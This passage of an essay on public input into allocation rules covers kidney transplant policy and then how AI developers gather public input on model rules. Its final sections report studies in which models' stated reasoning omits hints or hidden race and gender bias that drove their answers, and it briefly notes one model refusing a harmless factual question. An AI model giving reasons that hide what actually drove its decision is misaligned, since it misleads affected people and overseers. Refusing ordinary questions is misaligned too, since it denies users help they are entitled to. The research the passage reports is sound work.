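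They do have to trust the forecast. It helped that the registry ran the simulations, rather than the committee defending the proposal. But the simulations assumed that doctors and hospitals would behave as before, which was a serious weakness. Committee members expected that if older patients lost access to good kidneys, hospitals would accept more of the lower-quality ones for them. Wolfe and colleagues stated that the software could not predict such changes. They tried some runs with different assumptions about what hospitals would accept, but left them out of the report because the simplifications had caused problems.

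The forecasts for older patients might therefore have been too pessimistic. This was a reason to show a range of results, and the committee asked for one run with a moderate change in behaviour and another with a large one. A patient can understand "between 350 and 420 kidneys" as easily as a single number, and the range gives her a more accurate idea of how much the forecasters know.

### The adjustment that the process missed

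Neither the meetings nor the forecasts corrected an unfairness in how Black patients joined the queue. A patient who is not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time once her estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. A widely used equation from 2009 estimated kidney function from a blood test and multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would therefore get 20.9 and have to wait until her kidneys got worse, while a non-Black patient with the same blood test, age and sex could start building up time immediately.

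Laboratories often showed the adjustment openly by printing two figures, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. But it was part of the medical test, not the allocation rule, so people could debate every line of the rule without discussing it. The forecasts were also unlikely to reveal it, even when they showed results by ethnicity, because the simulations started from recorded waiting times. If the adjustment had taken two years off a patient's recorded waiting time, the simulation used the shorter time.

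The correction came later, from a different debate in which doctors, medical students and patients questioned the use of race in medicine generally. In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended an equation without race. The transplant network prohibited the old adjustment in 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to find Black candidates who had lost waiting time and apply to have it restored. The Associated Press reported that by mid-March 2024 more than 14,300 candidates had gained an average of two years of waiting time. A study by Khazanchi and colleagues linked the policy to higher transplant rates among Black patients (HealthDay, 2026).

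Restoring this time moved other people down the list, and some of them would have waited longer. There was a good justification for this, since the places they lost had depended on an error that held others back. That justification required an explanation, because nobody could have calculated how much time to restore without knowing that the equation contained a multiplier, when each patient had taken the test, and what the result would have been without the multiplier.

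### A replacement on hold

The network's board decided in December 2018 to allocate all organs through a new system called continuous distribution, according to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys & Pancreata Request for Feedback* (2022). The current rule sorts candidates into classes, and nobody in a lower class can overtake anyone in a higher one. The new system would instead add up a candidate's points for every relevant factor. If waiting time were worth up to 20 points and five years earned half of them, a candidate who had waited five years would get 10. Her points for other factors might then place her above someone who is in a higher class under the current rule.

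To help choose the weights, the network asked the public in early 2022 to compare eight considerations two at a time, for a total of 28 comparisons. One question compared a patient who was about to lose access to dialysis with a patient who had waited 10 to 15 years. Participants could rate the two as equally important or prefer one by up to 9 points. Larkin (2022) reports in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* that participants ranked the urgent patient first overall and living close to the donor hospital last.

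The exercise resembles the paired choices at 412 Food Rescue, but it reached few of the people waiting for a kidney. Of the 431 participants, 65 per cent worked at transplant hospitals, 10 per cent were patients and 1 per cent belonged to the general public or other groups. Most of the "patients" had already had a transplant or were related to someone who had. Larkin also reports results that weight six groups equally, but this gives about four members of the public, too few to be representative, as much influence as 280 hospital staff.

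In *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*, Larkin and White (2022) explain that the weights were to guide the network's committees, which also considered written comments, the law and their own priorities. Using the weights only as guidance was sensible because the sample was so unrepresentative. The comments also gave the committees arguments they could answer, whereas they could only count the numerical ratings. One person wanted past kidney donors to come first because they had given up their own spare. Another distrusted medical urgency as a criterion because hospitals might exaggerate it.

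Forecasting has become much faster since the earlier debate. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes software that simulates a year of allocation in about 15 seconds instead of more than six hours. Its developers ran 50,000 simulations and built a website where committee members could explore the results and look for better policies. Patients with the same access could test their own proposals instead of only reacting to the committee's. People must still decide how many life-years are worth a longer wait for someone who is hard to match.

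The old dispute has also returned. In comments the network published in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), one person at a meeting said the planned system closely resembled LYFT, which the community had rejected. The comparison may be unfair, since expected survival is only one of several considerations in the new score, but it shows why the committee needs to publish the score's effect on older patients as well as its weights.

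In July 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, stopped all new work on continuous distribution. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) attributes the decision to allocation out of sequence, in which the organisations that place organs skip people on the list. Yu's *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (2026) reports that 4,595 kidneys were allocated this way in 2024, at least ten times as many as in 2020. The organisations often skip candidates to place a kidney before it deteriorates, but they had also begun skipping much earlier in the list, typically around the 28th position instead of the 393rd.

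A patient may have accepted the 2014 rule because it came out of years of public argument, but that argument gives her no reason to accept losing a kidney to someone the rule ranked below her. The organisation that skipped her has to justify that decision separately.

The board heard in April 2026 that the practice had become less common since 2025, though some remedies were unfinished or on hold (OPTN, 2026). HRSA had said in January that the pause would last until the problem was corrected (*A Year in Review*, 2026). In July, HRSA (2026) announced a new contractor to support the network's policy committees but did not announce a restart of continuous distribution. The 2014 rule, with later changes, therefore remains in use.

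### Answering the people who lose out

The charity and the transplant network can give different answers to someone who loses out. If the pantry in the bread example asks why the shelter came first, the charity can show how each group ranked the two, explain that the shelter had gone longer without a donation, and add that people from several pantries helped build the rule. But the models store weights without the reasons for them, so the charity cannot use them to justify putting a long gap between donations ahead of poverty, even if the staff have a good argument for doing so.

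This may be enough for food. A pantry that misses Monday's bread can get Tuesday's vegetables, and over several months it can check whether its share is reasonable. A vote is a fair way to settle a disagreement when the losses are small and spread among many organisations. The charity could improve its answer with little effort by asking participants to write a sentence about each of their largest weights.

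A patient who is passed over for a kidney may not live to receive another offer, so she needs reasons for the decision. The network can tell a 66-year-old that it reserves one in five kidneys for the people likely to use them longest, that it rejected a rule that would have taken far more kidneys from her age group, and that her expected survival doesn't count against her when she competes for the rest. She can dispute this explanation, but it addresses the objection that people like her raised. Until 2023, the network had a much worse answer for Black patients who had lost waiting time, because it had never considered their complaint.

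The difference in time was just as large. The individual sessions at 412 Food Rescue took each participant between four and five hours, plus any extra questions they chose to answer at home. The kidney rule took ten years, and delay could cut patients' lives short. In 2012 the network forecast that the compromise would add 8,380 years of life for each year of transplants. At most part of the decade should count as lost, because the rule available at the start was LYFT, and adopting it early would have meant imposing it on the older patients who objected. But once the committee had a proposal that most people could accept, any further delay needed a very good reason.

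Some of the people with the most at stake took no part in either process. No one who eats the food built a model for 412 Food Rescue. The researchers relied on pantry and shelter staff to represent these clients, partly because clients rarely know where the food comes from and partly because the charity had no contact details for them. Clients may know little about dispatching, but they know whether a delivery of bread is useful to a family that already has some. Volunteers could have reached them by handing out a short questionnaire with the food. All but one of the participants were white, and the researchers planned to recruit more widely next time.

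The kidney debate was open to anyone, but people usually join one after a doctor has told them they may need a transplant. Those whose estimates kept them off the list had less reason to attend and might not have known the rule was already affecting them. To find them, the committee would have had to go to kidney clinics and ask who was still waiting to join the list, and why.

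## Language models, public input into their rules and the reasons they give

The food charity and the transplant network each shared out one scarce thing, so everyone who helped shape their rules knew what the rules were for. A large language model, which learns to produce text from vast amounts of existing text, has no single purpose. More than a billion people use such systems, and the same model can help a pupil with homework, answer a patient's questions and rank job applicants for an employer. Its developer cannot list everyone it will affect, but still has to write general rules for it, including when to refuse a request or avoid taking sides. Since 2023, two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have tried asking the public what those rules should be.

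### A constitution by public vote

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on written principles, which it calls a constitution. In the original method, a model judged which response to a prompt better fit a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and training made responses like that one more likely. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public write the principles.

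In 2023 researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, leaving out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, a third of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants could add their own after voting on 30, and they contributed 1,127. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that a new constitution could not achieve, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

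To choose among the statements, software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. It scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other, so a group twice as large as the other had no more weight in the score. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score among the selected statements was about 0.72.

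| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All participants agree | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Included |
| B | 98% | 65% | 87% | 0.64 | Left out |

Statement B has slightly more supporters, but too few of them are in the smaller group.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements for the software to treat them as a group. Suppose 30 deaf participants, all in a smaller group of 340, rejected a statement that everyone else supported. The statement would score 310 ÷ 340, or 0.91, and easily be included. The public constitution included a principle about adapting to people with disabilities, an emphasis that Anthropic's own constitution lacked, but only because people in both groups liked it.

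The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public and standard models scored almost the same on tests of knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 per cent) and school maths (85.6 and 85.2 per cent). The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. Human raters found the two about equally helpful but rated the standard model slightly more harmless, a lead equivalent to winning 53 per cent of comparisons.

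The two constitutions shared only about half of their ideas. The public one put more weight on objectivity, which seems to have affected the models' answers. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why the evidence indicates the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

A developer can therefore take principles from the public without making a model noticeably worse. It is less clear whether the model did what the public asked, because the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Under the public constitution, answers should be clear and concise and also reflect all sides, but an answer to a patient's question about a disputed treatment may not be able to do both.

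Participants had unusual influence over the questions because they could propose rules as well as reject them. But the researchers decided which proposals could become rules, and nobody asked participants whether Anthropic should build the model or which uses it should allow.

### Judging answers instead of rules

OpenAI keeps its rules in a document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who judged examples without having to read the rules. Each participant saw between five and 20 prompts, ranked four responses to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. This may overstate their support for the rules, because earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the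 model, which may have favoured responses that people like regardless of what the Model Spec said.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a commercial summary of the project, reproduces one adopted change, which clarified that a model may write political content for a broad audience about any topic, party or politician, as long as the content does not exploit people's individual characteristics to manipulate them. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. OpenAI postponed a popular proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults until it had worked out safeguards.

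OpenAI had a good reason for declining tailored political content, since people who judge one message at a time cannot see what millions of such messages might do to an election. But it could have given participants this reason and asked whether it changed their minds. It did not even check the final proposals with them, and it acknowledges that it may have misread what they wanted. OpenAI chose the prompts and made the decisions, so the participants could not refuse anything. To its credit, it published requests it had turned down, with its reasons, so outsiders can at least judge those reasons.

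The survey also collected participants' reasons. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 criteria that participants had rated or written for 986 prompts. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. One criterion called for a clear moral objection, and another for a neutral tone that did not scold. The full dataset keeps conflicting criteria like these. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria for each prompt and, as Hitzig and colleagues point out, often reflects the dominant views.

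These criteria could contribute more to a justification than the weights in the food charity's models, because a reader can see what people wanted and argue with it. But they are an imperfect guide to why people chose as they did. When people compared two new responses, they chose the one that scored higher on the criteria only a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Participants had also ranked the responses before they rated any criteria, so some may have been rationalising their choices. OpenAI says the criteria represent the participants' views and not its own, so it has not promised to follow them.

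### A constitution that gives reasons

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a much longer document that explains the reasons for its principles. Anthropic wrote it primarily for Claude, believing that a model trained on the reasons for a rule will handle unfamiliar situations better than one trained on the rule alone. Anthropic kept fixed rules for a few high-stakes matters, such as never giving significant help with a bioweapons attack.

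People can also read the reasons behind the rules. The constitution says Claude should put human oversight ahead of even its ethical judgement for now, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Someone who disagrees can argue that the danger comes from the overseers. They would have much less to respond to if the constitution only instructed Claude to accept oversight. The constitution therefore contains parts of a system-level justification, although Anthropic wrote it for a different reader.

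Anthropic took advice on this constitution from outside experts and asked earlier Claude models for comments, but the public did not vote on it. Abiri's main objection in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) is that transparency does not amount to democratic authorisation, because publishing a document does not make a company accountable to the people it affects. Abiri adds that the constitution does not mention the 2023 experiment or incorporate any of its lessons, even though the public's principles differed so much from the company's.

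The main objection is right, but the second is slightly overstated. An idea can appear in only one of two lists without contradicting the other. Anthropic also says that under the new constitution Claude should draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal rigour, which resembles the impartiality that the public asked for. But the public got no assurance that this will stay in the document. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and Abiri notes that models for the US military need not follow it. A person affected by one of those models cannot rely on the published reasons.

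Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes later discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Long conversations can bring out objections that don't fit into a short statement on Polis. Anthropic says the discussions "might inform" the constitution, but the company invites the groups, sets the subject and makes the final decision. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, asks whether outside examiners will ever have meaningful authority to amend the constitution.

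### Where participation thins out

In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue that projects like these run into a limit they call the participatory ceiling. (A foundation model is a general model that others adapt for particular uses.) They applied the scale that runs from consulting people to letting them own a project, and found that most input into general models stays near the consultation end. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI could propose rules and vote on them, but had almost no say over the model's purpose or what happened to it afterwards.

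They give two reasons for the ceiling on participation. First, large companies control these models and have little incentive to share that control. Second, even if the companies were willing, participants know most about their own circumstances, while a model meant for everyone needs rules that apply everywhere. For example, a teacher asked whether being respectful matters more than conveying clear intentions can only speculate. If a school asks her about a tutoring tool for her own classroom, she can describe what is likely to go wrong.

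Suresh and colleagues therefore propose adding two layers above the general model. They illustrate these layers with a hypothetical tool that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients.

| Layer | What people shape | In the medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The general model | The developer provides basic functions and responds to problems that users of the other layers report |
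| Subfloor | Data, standards and governance for one field | Patient organisations pool recordings of different dialects and accents, and choose which harms to test for |
| Surface | One use in one place | Patients and staff at a hospital decide whether they want the tool at all |

Unlike participants in the company projects, the hospital's patients could refuse the tool. They could also build on the tests for common faults that the patient organisations would already have done.

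*Ownership, Not Just Happy Talk* (Tseng, Young and colleagues, 2025) describes work on designing a language model that journalists would help to shape. Members of the research team organised a workshop in April 2026 on governing AI collectively in newsrooms. In its report on the workshop, the Brown University Data Science Institute (2026) warns that a few technology companies control much of the infrastructure behind commercial AI. Journalists who governed a model for their own field might still depend on one of those companies for the underlying model.

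The layers also leave a gap, because many people use a general chatbot directly, without a hospital or newsroom in between. Whether the chatbot should write tailored political messages matters even to voters who never use it, and no single school or clinic can decide that for them. Somebody has to set a general rule, and even limited public participation can reveal objections the developer missed. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests guiding models by law, since legislatures at least in principle make it through open and accountable processes. That seems sensible for matters lawmakers have settled, such as discrimination in hiring. Law is less helpful in deciding how a chatbot should discuss a political dispute, and it differs between the countries where people use the same model.

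*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes removing the limit on participation by building AI systems from many specialised models that different groups contribute. The prototype relied on academic contributors. To take part, a patients' group would need someone who could build a model.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tests a much less demanding way for people to take part. An AI agent interviews a person about a policy, then argues on her behalf in a discussion with other people's agents. In the experiment, 746 Americans divided a budget between AI safety priorities in three ways and rated their satisfaction out of ten.

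| Process | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Joining a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Sending an agent to the discussion | 6.9 |
| Giving an interview to a single AI, which then decided | 6.1 |

Participants rated the first two about equally fair. Anthis and colleagues emphasise that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, but that figure comes from another questionnaire. On the scale in the table, agents closed only about half the gap. None of the three processes involved a discussion with other people, so the experiment shows little about how agents compare with a public meeting.

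Agents could also create new inequalities. In simulated discussions, a person's views had more influence on the budget if she told her agent to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Agents built on one company's model had more influence than agents built on four others. People who could afford a better agent, or knew how to instruct it, might therefore get more of what they wanted. The researchers had chosen the topics and the four priorities for each, so participants could not have their agents argue for any other priority.

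These tools can collect more opinions, but a company can still ignore them, whether they come from agents or people. The tools also don't give a rejected job applicant a justification for an employer's use of a general model to rank applicants. The employer has to provide that itself, because no public vote on the model's rules considered whether the model should rank people.

### Fluent reasons for almost any decision

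Suppose the employer also asks the model to write to the people it rejects. Zhou and Joachims needed a separate program and a search through public records to defend a racist system's decisions, but a language model can write a sensible paragraph in favour of either decision in a few seconds. The old worry that a justification may hide the real reasons for a decision therefore applies even if nobody at the company intends to deceive.

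Many models write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, and researchers have tested whether the reasons they state are the ones that drove their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to that answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably influenced it. In such cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail did not show that the stated reasons were complete.

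Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found a similar problem without planting hints. They asked models questions such as whether X was larger than Y, and then whether Y was larger than X. Some models tended to answer yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. The rate of these contradictions ranged from 13 per cent of question pairs for GPT-4o mini to 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Contradictions this obvious may become rare as models improve. But the same Claude model usually failed to mention the hints in the other experiment, so consistent answers do not guarantee that a model has disclosed what influenced them.

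The evidence closest to the rejected applicant's case comes from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Karvonen and Marks asked models to screen CVs and varied the details that indicated an applicant's race and gender. When the instructions included realistic details about the employer, the models favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 per cent. The models' written reasoning did not reveal this bias, so, as with the airport scanners, somebody had to compare the results to find it. A rejected white man could have read all the reasoning and found only remarks about his experience and skills.

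All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may disclose more. The experiments still show that a plausible account from a model is weak evidence of how it reached its answer. The same caution applies when a model endorses its own rules, because it can endorse a principle in one conversation and break it in the next. Huang and colleagues found that the public model tended to agree with principles from the public constitution when asked about them, which suggests that training had changed what the model says about those principles.

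### Why the mismatch matters more to an affected person

For someone who uses a chatbot to make up her own mind, unfaithful reasons are often harmless. If she asks whether to take a fixed-rate mortgage and gets a sound argument, she can check the argument and act on it, whatever produced it. A rejected job applicant did not make the decision herself, so she needs to know whether the stated reason played any part in it. If the decision depended on her name but the letter cites her lack of retail experience, she may spend two years working in a shop without improving her chances, or decide not to appeal.

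She also has little chance of noticing the mismatch, because she has only one letter. The researchers found it by giving a model the same case many times with one detail changed. She can't rely on how specific the letter is, either. In the German experiment, people rated decisions as much fairer when the reasons applied a rule to the particular case. Human officials often save time by sending everyone the same vague phrase, as French universities do with "insufficient level", and applicants can see that it is uninformative. A language model can write a specific reason for each of 10,000 applicants at almost no cost, so specific letters, which people find most convincing, are no longer evidence that anyone considered their case.

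Courts usually take a judge's stated reasons at face value too, but a judge has to sign the opinion, and a higher court can check whether those reasons support the ruling. An employer that just forwards a model's paragraph hasn't checked the reasons in it. In the EU, the paragraph might also fail the standard the Court of Justice set in CK's case, because it may not describe what the model did.

The employer can test a stated reason before sending it to the applicant. Suppose the model rejects an application in 95 out of 100 runs. If it still rejects the application 95 times after the employer adds two years of retail experience, the employer should not give lack of experience as the reason. If rejections fall to 20, experience did matter. The applicant's name could also have mattered, so the employer would have to change the name separately and compare results across many applicants.

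A better approach would be to settle the reasons before the decision. The employer would publish its criteria, have a member of staff check each application against them, and report that person's findings in the letter. The model could help with the wording, as long as the member of staff had really made the decision.
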